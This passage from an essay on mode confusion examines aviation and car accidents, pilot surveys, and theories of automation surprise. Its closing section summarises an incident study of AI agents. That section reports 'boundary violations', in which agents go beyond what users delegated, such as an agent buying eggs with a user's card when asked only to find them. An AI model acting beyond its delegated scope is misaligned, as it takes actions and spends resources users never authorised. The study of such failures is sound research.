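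Task-based models add the operator's goals and the steps she takes to reach them. Human factors engineers have long used these models to describe both how operators work and how they should work. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) brought them into model checking, so that the program searches the combined behavior of the operator and the machine. Unlike Rushby's pilot, who can press any button at any time for no reason, an operator with a task model follows a procedure. The analyst can then check whether following it correctly leads to a safe result.

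The analyst can also have the computer generate mistakes in the procedure. Researchers did this for a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers, and found a problem caused by an error in programming the pump. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such searches are appealing because failures often come from interactions nobody expected. But a search that includes every possible mistake can return many failures, most of which may be very unlikely. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang therefore added the probability of each error.

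A task model could catch the forgotten clearance. Its procedure would include entering a new altitude after every clearance, and the generated errors would include skipping that step. The program would then find a flight that levels off at 5,000 feet with a clearance for 8,000, provided the analyst had also specified that the aircraft should end up at its cleared altitude.

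## Whether knowing the mode is enough: evidence from accidents

Some crews in accidents knew which mode the automation was in, so we can use their accidents to test whether mode confusion is a loss of awareness or a mismatch between the operator's goals and the automation's tasks. Knowing the mode should protect an operator if the problem is a loss of awareness, but with a mismatch she may know the mode and still have the wrong task running.

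Hourizi and Johnson (2001), in *Unmasking Mode Errors*, traced mode errors to gaps in the knowledge available to pilots in the cockpit. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Hourizi and Johnson doubt that avoiding mode confusion alone would reduce the number of crashes caused by automation surprises, and think the underlying problem is that the operator perceives too little to keep track of the mode. If they are right, a pilot who has lost track of the mode has probably also lost track of other things, such as speed or height. Removing one confusing mode would leave the pilot just as badly informed about the rest.

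One reply is that the disagreement is partly about words, since Bredereke and Lankenau count faulty perception among the causes of mode confusion. Another is that work on modes helps in practice. According to *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), a handful of redesigned cockpit interfaces have removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the new interfaces would have led to fewer crashes.

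A more direct test is to take an accident, suppose that the crew had known the mode, and ask whether the mismatch would have disappeared. The answer depends on what counts as knowing. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) gives a definition of mode confusion, taken from Joshi and colleagues, that covers both a crew who believe they are in a different mode and a crew who don't understand what the mode does. A pilot can know the mode's name from the display without knowing what the automation is doing in that mode or what target it is working towards.

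Knowing which mode is active is sometimes enough to prevent a mistake. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed in France after descending much too fast. Rosenkrans quotes the accident report as saying that the crew commanded this rate unintentionally because they believed the autopilot was in another vertical mode. This mistake is easy to make when the same window can show either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A crew who knew the mode would presumably have seen that the number was wrong for it.

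### A lost altitude and a lost position

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 nearing Miami, could not get a landing gear light to come on. They set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they worked on the problem. According to an accident list from the research organization MITRE, a light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, and the crew did not hear the altitude alert. The aircraft gradually descended and crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew had failed to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight.

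If one of the crew had known that altitude hold was off, he could have switched it back on. Reading the altimeter would have helped just as much, because it showed that the aircraft was losing height whatever the mode. The case fits Hourizi and Johnson's argument because the crew were watching neither the altimeter nor the mode label, and would probably have missed a clearer label too.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty was off course for far longer. In June 1995, it was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that followed a planned route using positions from a satellite receiver. Soon after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone, and the autopilot kept steering by these estimates. Wind and current carried the ship about 17 miles off its route. After about 34 hours, it ran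 aground near Nantucket.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, as well as poor training and shortcomings in the equipment's design. The autopilot had not changed mode. An officer who checked it would have found it following the route as usual, but she would have had to look at the small "DR" on the receiver to learn that the positions were estimates. Knowing the mode of the device that does the task is therefore not enough when the task depends on another device whose mode has changed.

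### One label for two modes

The crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 could have read the mode display correctly and still been misled. The Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) reconstructed what the pilots could have known.

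Controllers had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet until it was above the normal glidepath, so the crew had to lose height and speed together. They selected vertical speed mode to descend, and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle. The crew wanted idle thrust, but the autothrottle selected it because it had entered the mode for the last moments of an automatic landing. It entered that mode because the altimeter read minus 7 feet, the flaps were out and the aircraft had left altitude hold.

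The display shows "RETARD" in both this landing mode and an ordinary descent mode. After the descent mode, the autothrottle normally protects a selected speed, but in the landing mode it keeps the engines at idle and pulls the levers back if the pilot pushes them forward. Meanwhile, the autopilot continued to follow the glidepath to the runway.

For 70 seconds, the aircraft slowed down and descended as the crew expected. The speed then fell below the one they had selected, and they didn't notice for another 30 seconds while completing the landing checklist. A vibrating control column warned them that the aircraft was close to a stall, but they could not recover in time, and nine people died.

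An expert might have worked out the problem from the display, since "MCP SPD" should have appeared when the crew selected vertical speed. Dekker thought a first officer on his 17th flight in a 737 was unlikely to readily recall that detail. The crew also had reason to think the trouble they had noticed earlier with the left altimeter didn't matter, because they were using the right autopilot, which has its own altimeter. They could not have learned from the manuals or training that the autothrottle always takes its height from the left one.

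To notice that the automation had dropped the speed task, the pilots would have had to notice two things that had not happened: the aircraft had not stopped slowing down, and the mode had not changed again. Dekker concluded that people find this very difficult, particularly when the automation has so far done what they expected. Because the pilots died, no one can fully confirm his account. He had the voice recording, but he inferred much of what they believed from their training and documents, and he cautioned that such evidence never fully explains why people acted as they did.

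### Asiana 214

Investigators could interview the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco from Seoul in clear weather. The radio glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, which he had flown for 33.5 hours with instructors. The pilot monitoring him was working as an instructor for the first time.

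A controller told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and they descended too slowly. A little over five miles out, they were at 2,250 feet, about 450 feet too high. The pilot entered 3,000 feet in the altitude window, the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing.

The pilot then selected flight level change mode, expecting to descend faster. In that mode, the automation takes the aircraft to the altitude set in the window. The pilot had set 3,000 feet, so the engines powered up and the aircraft began to climb. According to NTSB investigator William Bramble, the pilot had apparently forgotten entering that altitude less than a minute earlier (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

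The pilot knew which mode he had selected but had lost track of its target, so the automation was climbing while he wanted to descend. He noticed almost at once because the nose came up. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, so it stopped performing a task he still needed.

Cox, another NTSB investigator, explained that in HOLD the autothrottle's motors are disengaged and the pilot sets the thrust with the levers. Boeing added the mode so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without switching the autothrottle off. Once the autothrottle entered HOLD on the accident flight, it was no longer controlling the speed, and the pilots didn't know it.

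| Point in the approach | What the pilot wanted | What the automation was doing about speed and height |
|---|---|---|
| A little over five miles out | To descend faster | Descending too slowly, in vertical speed mode |
| After he selected flight level change | To descend faster | Adding thrust and climbing towards 3,000 feet |
| After he pulled the levers to idle | To slow down, then hold the approach speed | Nothing, with the autothrottle in HOLD |
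| Passing 500 feet at 137 knots | To hold 137 knots | Nothing |

As the aircraft passed 1,300 feet at 165 knots, the pilot set the speed selector to 137, but the autothrottle would not act on that target. The speed was falling anyway, so for a while the autothrottle appeared to be following the setting.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at exactly the right speed and very close to the correct path. However, the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, while staying on the path required about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued.

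The speed then fell below 137 knots. According to Bramble, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice this, and the pilot flying took at least 24. When the instructor said "It's low," the pilot apparently thought he meant the flight path and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall just before the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. Judging from the heights and descent rates in Lacagnina's account, the speed task had been missing for roughly a minute.

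HOLD had appeared on the mode display, highlighted for ten seconds. Neither pilot noticed it, nor did a relief first officer observing from the seat behind them. Reading the label would probably not have been enough for the pilot flying. He told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working" and would control the speed again after he had moved the levers. He also counted on a function that activates the autothrottle at low speed, but it doesn't operate in HOLD. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to his faulty mental model.

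A ground instructor told investigators that he had warned his students, including this pilot, about the exceptions to automatic speed control. If the instructor remembered correctly, the pilot had either forgotten the warning or failed to connect it with what he was doing. Investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots and instructors, so a callout of "HOLD" might not have prompted anyone else to act either.

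Other cues were weak or went unused. The pilot had not trimmed the aircraft, so he was already pulling on the column with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed, which made the few extra pounds he needed as the aircraft slowed harder to feel. The airspeed was on the display in front of him, but he was busy with the descent and believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. This fits Hourizi and Johnson's emphasis on perception, although what he perceived depended on what he thought he could leave to the automation.

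The crew also came close to restoring the speed task by accident, without knowing that they had lost it. Asiana had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors and then switching one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once returns the autothrottle to speed control. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, records that the crew switched them off at different times, so the reset never happened. In ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, Bramble estimated that a properly re-engaged autothrottle would have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

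The NTSB included mode confusion in the probable cause of the crash, along with the badly managed descent, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed complex, inadequately described automation as a contributing factor. According to KQED, Asiana acknowledged that its crew failed to monitor the speed but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it.

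Boeing test pilots later tried the approach in a simulator from the point where the crew were 450 feet too high. They could not stabilize the aircraft by the time it reached 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on the rate of descent. Understanding the mode would therefore not have let the crew fly a stable approach within those limits. It might still have prevented the crash, because holding 137 knots would have left them enough speed to abandon the landing later.

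### A captain who knew the mode

The crew of China Airlines Flight 140 knew almost from the start that the automation was in a mode they didn't want. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying an Airbus A300 towards the runway at Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which put the automation into go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The captain noticed within seconds and told him to disengage it. On the voice recording, the captain later reminded him that he was still in go-around mode.

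The two men failed to get out of the mode. With the autopilot engaged, the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending. This did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode, and the autopilot counteracted it by tilting the horizontal tail almost as far as it would go in the nose-up direction. They switched the autopilot off after about half a minute, but the tail stayed where it was. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

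Japanese investigators found that the crew had not sufficiently understood how to change the mode or what would happen if they overrode the autopilot. According to the 2008 article by Rosenkrans, the US Federal Aviation Administration later named conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot as a contributing factor. The captain knew the mode's name and general purpose, but to stop the conflict he also had to know how to leave the mode and what it was doing to the tail.

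The case also shows a limit of the goals-and-tasks account. Once the crew had disconnected the autopilot, it was no longer doing a task they didn't want, so the first consistency requirement was met again, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. An operator who takes over has to deal with any effects the task has left behind as well as the task itself.

### The right mode and the wrong turn

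In an incident in Australia, a mismatch arose while the aircraft was in the mode the crew had selected. On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 left Cairns with its lateral navigation mode active. To avoid high terrain, the crew had to turn left onto a track of 030 degrees. The correct position of that track over the ground depended on where they began the turn and how tightly they turned.

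According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026), the flight management system appeared to have fixed the track's position too early, before the aircraft began its turn. The first officer flew a tighter turn by hand and reached 030 degrees to the left of the computed track. The flight director was still commanding a right turn towards that track when the first officer engaged the autopilot. The aircraft followed the command and turned right, towards the high terrain.

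The captain saw this and told the first officer to turn left. Twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot, the first officer selected heading mode with a heading of 030 degrees. The aircraft had reached 058 degrees by then, and it turned back.

Nothing in the ATSB's account suggests that the pilots were mistaken about the mode. They wanted to continue along the track they had just joined, but the autopilot was steering for another one. This was a mismatch between goal and task, although the captain noticed it too soon for it to become a lasting case of mode confusion. Some analysts would exclude this case as a malfunction, because the avionics maker, Honeywell, said that the system had ended the first leg of the departure early. But the autopilot correctly followed the target it had, and the system was designed not to recalculate the track during the turn.

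Even so, the ATSB found that the unexpected guidance and some altimeter alerts took up the crew's attention and delayed their discovery that the landing gear was still down. They had missed the usual callout after takeoff. When the captain finally retracted the gear, the aircraft was flying at 243 knots, 8 knots above the limit for retraction, and it reached 252 knots before the gear was up.

### What the crews needed to know

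The last column of the table gives a judgement about each case, not a finding by its investigators.

| Case | Goal at stake | What the automation was doing | Time before the crew noticed | Requirement that failed | Would the mode's name have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | Staying at 2,000 feet | Flying without holding the altitude | Up to about four minutes | Second | Yes |
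| Royal Majesty | Staying on the route | Steering by estimated positions | About 34 hours | Second | Only the receiver's |
| Turkish 1951 | Reaching and holding the selected speed | Keeping the engines at idle | About 100 seconds | Second, then also the first | No, two modes shared it |
| Asiana 214, before HOLD | Descending | Climbing towards 3,000 feet | Seconds | Both | No, the pilot knew it |
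| Asiana 214, in HOLD | Holding 137 knots | Nothing about the speed | About a minute | Second | Probably not |
| China Airlines 140 | Landing | Climbing away and tilting the tail | Seconds for the mode, longer for the tail | First | No, the captain knew it |
| Alliance Embraer | Staying on the 030-degree track | Turning towards a wider track | Under 12 seconds | Both | No, the mode was right |

Hourizi and Johnson were right to doubt that knowing the mode is enough, at least if knowing the mode means knowing its name. Their explanation, poor perception, fits only some of the accidents. It accounts well for Eastern 401, but the captain at Nagoya had perceived the mode, and the Turkish crew could not have told the two "RETARD" modes apart by looking more closely at the label.

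In every row of the table, an operator who knew what the automation was doing, and with what target, would have seen the mismatch. This supports a fuller version of the awareness account, in which the operator has to know the automation's task. It also brings that account close to the goals-and-tasks account, since she recognizes the mismatch by comparing the task with her goal. She may still lack the time or knowledge to correct it.

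Two of these accidents involved the autothrottle, as did eight of the eleven mode confusion accidents that Silva and Hansman (2016) examined in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*. The other three of the eleven involved other automation and ended with the aircraft flying into the ground while still under control.

Silva and Hansman call the common element divergence, an inconsistency between the system's actual state and what the operator assumes it to be that is large enough to affect the outcome. They used a model of how people take in and process information to look for the step at which each crew's assumption went wrong. Their explanation is based on awareness, but it excludes harmless false beliefs, which the plain awareness account counts as confusion.

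Their definition doesn't mention goals, though an analyst may need them to see why a wrong assumption mattered. The Asiana pilot's assumption that the autothrottle would control the speed had little effect while he wanted to slow down, but it became dangerous when he wanted to stop slowing down. The Turkish crew were in the same position. Pilots on an approach often want idle thrust at first, which may partly explain why autothrottle confusion lasts.

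Controls that work differently in different modes, such as throttle levers, add to the difficulty. Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents* describes a study that found these controls sometimes started the sequence of events and sometimes made it harder for the crew to intervene in time. Asiana's pilot changed the autothrottle's mode by moving the levers. On the Turkish aircraft, if the crew had pushed the levers forward without doing anything else, the autothrottle would have pulled them back.

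### Why accidents can't show how often this happens

Investigators study accidents because they ended badly, and researchers choose among those because mode confusion seems to have played a part. Eight autothrottle cases out of eleven therefore don't show that autothrottles cause nearly three-quarters of all mode confusion. Confusion about the autothrottle may be more likely to end in a crash, since it tends to become apparent near the ground. The accidents also can't show how often a crew loses a task and recovers it without harm, because no one investigates those flights as accidents.

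Rosenkrans's 2008 article includes a 2007 report from the captain of a DC-9 cruising at about 34,000 feet. His first officer was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb mode. In light turbulence, neither pilot immediately noticed the slow climb. An altitude alert sounded at 34,250 feet, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and descended. Much as on Eastern 401, the autopilot had stopped holding altitude without the crew realizing it at first, but this crew heard the alert and was still thousands of feet above the ground.

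In another report from 2007, wake turbulence disturbed a Boeing 737 during a turn, and its heading mode changed so that it no longer turned to the selected heading. Neither pilot recognized the change, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected the crew. Nobody was hurt. Whether such an error is fatal depends partly on the aircraft's height, the traffic, and whether an alert or a controller catches the error, so an investigator who saw only the fatal cases might mistakenly conclude that losing track of the mode caused the deaths by itself.

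Hindsight creates a related problem. The pilot had no hint at the time about which abbreviation on the display mattered. An investigator knows which one mattered after the crash, and can easily assume that a pilot who had read it would have acted. The "No" and "Probably not" entries in the table are better supported where a recording or an interview shows what a pilot knew, as for Nagoya and Asiana, than where Dekker had to work from manuals.

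Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused uncommanded changes of vertical mode. Eleven of the twelve pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path, although the display announced every change normally. This is strong evidence that an ordinary announcement often fails, but it doesn't show what the pilots would have done if they had taken in the announcement.

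To test whether knowing the mode is enough, researchers could give four groups of crews the same mode change without warning. The first group would have only the normal display. In the second, a colleague would call out the name of the new mode and have the pilot repeat it. In the third, the colleague would say what had changed for the task, for example that the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed. The fourth would get an alert when the speed left the intended range. The name would be enough for trained pilots if the second group did as well as the third, but not if the second group repeated the name correctly and still let the speed fall. Researchers would need to measure recovery separately from noticing, and include harmless mode changes to see whether the extra information also led crews to intervene when they shouldn't.

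Recordings of ordinary flights would help establish how often mismatches occur. After the Cairns incident, the ATSB looked at earlier departures by the same aircraft and found two more on which the system had computed the wider track. Both crews followed the flight director onto that track. The recordings don't show whether the pilots had intended a tighter turn, so a study of mismatches would also need a record of what the crews wanted, such as their clearances and callouts.

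## Whether it is a rare failure or part of ordinary work: cockpits, cars and software agents

Pilots in a Dutch survey reported about three automation surprises each a year, almost none of which caused any damage. If that is roughly right, the crashes at Amsterdam and San Francisco were rare outcomes of something pilots deal with routinely. Some researchers see mode confusion as a lapse that better attention could eliminate. Others see surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complicated system, and argue that people relabel it as error once they know that a flight ended badly.

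### Complacency and sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared one model from each side.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) complacency model, an operator trusts the automation too much and pays less attention to what it is doing, until she loses track of it. She becomes more careless the longer nothing contradicts her trust, but a single failure may reduce that trust considerably. Under this model, researchers can judge the operator against an assumed best way to divide her attention. The remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency.

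In the sensemaking model of Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), an operator keeps fitting what she observes into a frame, her current understanding of the situation, and uses it to anticipate what comes next. She may ignore cues that don't fit until the discrepancy becomes large enough to surprise her. She then revises or replaces the frame. On this model, airlines should prepare crews for surprise by having them practise with ambiguous and conflicting information.

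Calling a pilot complacent means judging that she should have checked more often, and hindsight can affect that judgment. Nobody criticizes her for not checking the altimeter for a minute if the autopilot holds the altitude, but people call the same minute a failure to monitor if the autopilot has stopped holding it. De Boer and Dekker side with safety researchers who say that terms like "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness" explain nothing and only blame the operator. They have a point, since an operator delegates a task partly so that she can check it less often. But she can still check it too seldom, as the crew of Eastern 401 did, and that would have been unwise even if they had not crashed.

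### Two hundred Dutch pilots

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, had first used the Dutch survey to estimate how often surprises occur. They recruited pilots through the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, pilots' websites and briefings before flights. Two hundred filled in the questionnaire. Just over half were captains, and the median pilot had 7,500 flying hours. The researchers asked them about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event.

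The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 110 flights. In 90 percent of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

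De Boer and Dekker then used some of the answers to test the two models. They looked for three points on which the models make different predictions:

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust in the automation? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% chose 4 or more on a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust) |
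| Who discovered it? | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot herself | 89% the pilot, 7% an alerting system, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor situational awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input, 19% lack of knowledge, 12% too much trust, 8% poor situational awareness |

They concluded that the answers fit the sensemaking model on all three points. The evidence for this is weaker than for the survey's rates.

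According to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a single failure *may* cause a considerable loss of trust, so the model is consistent with many pilots reporting none. De Boer and Dekker's statistical tests also do little to test either model, because they show only that pilots did not choose the possible answers equally often, and neither model predicts that they would.

The question about discovery tended to favor events that pilots had noticed themselves, because they were recalling a time when they had exclaimed in surprise, and people usually do that at something they have noticed. A pilot who never found out that she was in the wrong mode had nothing to report, but under the complacency model, those are the cases in which an alert or a colleague should matter most. De Boer and Dekker also mention that pilots may remember events better if they resolved them themselves, although they consider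 this explanation slightly far-fetched.

Pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause. De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as a lack of understanding, because certified aircraft systems seldom break and pilots may call any unexpected behaviour a malfunction. That is plausible for many of the events, but the most common answer supports their model only when reinterpreted this way. Real faults do cause surprises, as the faulty radio altimeter did at Amsterdam.

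The percentages for causes also have different bases. Pilots named 315 causes for 180 events. The 63 percent for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63 percent of 315 is more than 180. But the 12 percent for too much trust is a share of causes. Thirty-eight pilots named it, which is 21 percent of events. If the 19 percent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When De Boer and Dekker asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than too much trust, 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

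The survey therefore supports the view that surprise is part of ordinary work, but it does not show that complacency is unimportant. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that it has the usual limits of a voluntary questionnaire. Pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, which would make the rate too high.

### Two mode confusions a year

Avi-Go's trade article *Automation Surprise* reports that a pilot has two mode confusion events a year on average, and credits the finding to a survey of 145 pilots by Joris Field. The original survey is very probably the one in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022), which has the same number of respondents and average, and also identifies vertical navigation as the main source of confusion.

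Albano and colleagues put their questionnaire online in June 2021 and recruited pilots through an association of crew members at the airline Gol and through message groups. Eighty-one percent of respondents flew the Boeing 737. A third reported no mode confusion in the past year of flying, and about half reported one to three events. The average was 2.01 events, with a margin of error of 0.40.

Pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", so the average depends on how the researchers converted ranges into numbers. Using the middle of each range, and 20 for "more than 20", gives an average of exactly 2.01. By that calculation, the two pilots with the highest answers account for about a tenth of all the events. One of them also said he rarely experienced mode confusion, so he may have ticked the wrong box.

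The two surveys asked about different things, and Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, applied another definition to reports that US pilots submitted to a national reporting system.

| Study | What counts as an event | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| De Boer and Hurts | The pilot exclaims something like "What is it doing now?" | Confusion that never leads to a surprise |
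| Albano and colleagues | The pilot considers that she experienced mode confusion | Confusion she never discovers, and surprises in a mode she had identified correctly |
| Trippe and Mauro | The pilot reports that the automation did something unexpected, such as sounding an alert, moving the controls or disconnecting | Events that the pilot doesn't think worth reporting |

An example from the Dutch survey shows how much the definition matters. When a pilot already on an approach programs a new one, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the new approach starts. The pilot who described this said the reason was clear, but that "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". This counts as an automation surprise, even though the pilot may not have been wrong about the mode.

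Albano and colleagues define mode confusion as a kind of automation surprise, which is consistent with the surveys' rates of two mode confusions and three surprises a year. But these rates don't show that two-thirds of surprises are mode confusions, because the surveys took place in different countries, with different aircraft and different questions.

The surveys do agree that pilots usually notice by themselves. In Brazil, this was 81 percent of the answers. Another 17 percent named the other crew member, compared with 5 percent in the Dutch survey. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference, because a pilot can learn from a colleague that she has the wrong mode, but is more likely to exclaim at something she has seen herself. Alerting systems accounted for only 1 percent. Cockpits may still need alerts, because these figures also leave out the events that nobody noticed.

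Experience seems to help. Among Brazilian pilots with more than 12,000 hours, 53 percent reported no mode confusion in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those with fewer than 4,000. If long, trouble-free use mainly made people careless, one would expect the opposite. But a questionnaire can't rule out that experienced pilots are worse at noticing or admitting confusion. The pilots clearly thought attention mattered too, since the causes they named most often were high workload and poor awareness of modes, 41 times each, followed by fatigue.

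The pilots were most confused by three modes of vertical navigation, in which the aircraft follows a descent path that the flight computer has calculated in advance using a wind forecast. In an unexpected tailwind, the aircraft speeds up to stay on the path and may drift up to 150 feet above it. If it still can't keep to the path without accelerating further, the automation switches from the path mode to a speed mode and abandons the path. It has then dropped a task the pilot relies on, meeting the altitudes along the route, and taken up the task of keeping the speed within limits. A "DRAG REQUIRED" message appears on the unit the pilots use to program the route, but it gives no advance warning of the mode change and doesn't state it explicitly. The pilots then have to get the aircraft back onto its path late in the descent, when they are already busy. Forty of the pilots mentioned having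 to correct the vertical path after a mode confusion, and twelve mentioned an unstable approach that led to a go-around.

### When a car drops one of two tasks

A driver with modern assistance systems can delegate steering and speed at once, but the car may treat them as separate tasks. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, requires both Traffic Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer to be engaged, as the NTSB (2021) explained after a fatal crash in Texas. In the Model S that Janssen and colleagues used for their hidden Markov framework, turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on.

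This makes sense to an engineer. A driver who turns the wheel has shown that she wants to steer, but not that she wants to slow down. If the car also turned off its speed control, it might start slowing mid-swerve, with other cars close behind. The problem with leaving speed control on arises after the swerve.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 65 with both functions on. She turns the wheel to avoid something on the road, and the steering function switches off. The car goes on holding 65. What happens next depends on what she thinks she is still relying on the car for:

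| What the driver believes | What she relies on the car for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both functions are still on | Speed and steering | Nobody steers, so the second consistency requirement fails |
| Both functions are off | Nothing | The car holds 65 when she lifts her foot for a curve, so the first requirement fails once she wants to slow down |
| Only the steering is off | Speed | Both requirements hold |

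The first mistake is harder to discover because the speed control stays on. The driver can feel the car holding 65 by itself, just as it did when both functions were on. On a straight road, it may also stay in its lane for a few seconds without anyone steering. In the second case, she could discover her mistake by noticing that the car was keeping its speed without her foot on the pedal.

Two simulator studies from 2026 bear on how well drivers would catch such a change, although neither measured how often drivers misjudged the mode.

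*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) compared where people looked during manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. Participants were slower to look at the speedometer during automated driving, which the paper attributes to their having delegated control. This is a sensible response to delegation, but it means a driver may be slow to check the instrument that would show that the car had stopped controlling its speed.

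*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested drivers with a silent failure. The automation gave no warning as the simulated car followed a path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The system was Level 2, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it throughout. A driver who failed to act could still have known that the automation was on and steering, so the study tests supervision rather than knowledge of the mode. The researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects falsely and cause collisions, so these drivers had more reason to be alert than most people on an ordinary trip.

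Neither study provides a figure to set beside the pilots' two or three events a year.

### A crash in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, killing a person inside. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The residential street ended at an intersection where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight. It was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour when it crashed, and the street's speed limit was 30.

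Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the software was on. This can be consistent with the data, because a driver can engage a system and still override it with his foot, as with ordinary cruise control. Fortune took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, but that doesn't settle what the driver thought the car was doing.

This would be a case of mode confusion only if the driver was relying on the car for something it was no longer doing, such as controlling its speed or making the turn. The preliminary findings don't include what he believed, why he pressed the pedal, or whether the system kept steering after he overrode it, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The crash shows that a driver's input can override such a system with fatal results, but the evidence so far doesn't show that he was confused about the mode.

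An earlier fatal crash fits the complacency model better than anything in the pilot surveys. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, although the car gave seven visual and six audible warnings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a habit that formed while the system worked as expected. He seems to have known that Autopilot was on, so a better mode indicator would not have given him any new information.

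### Software agents that do more than the user asked

The Tesla crash is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified to find out how the interaction between people and AI agents breaks down. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total, for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 records. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 because the record did not involve a real agent, there was no real failure, or the failure was not in the interaction with people.

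Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in a random sample of 200 incidents and grouped the descriptions into categories. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had twelve categories, and an incident can belong to several. When the two researchers classified 139 incidents independently, they agreed well beyond chance on every category. They also distinguished between low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and high autonomy, where the agent acts by itself between the times the user is involved.

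In a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 incidents that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 altogether. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of categories looks more complete than the list of incidents.

The largest category, "boundary violation", has 261 incidents and covers cases where an agent goes beyond what the user understood she had delegated in the current task. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Boundary violations made up about 38 percent of the incidents at both levels of autonomy. Some have little to do with delegating a series of actions. For example, a student asked an image program to make her portrait look more professional and got back a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes.

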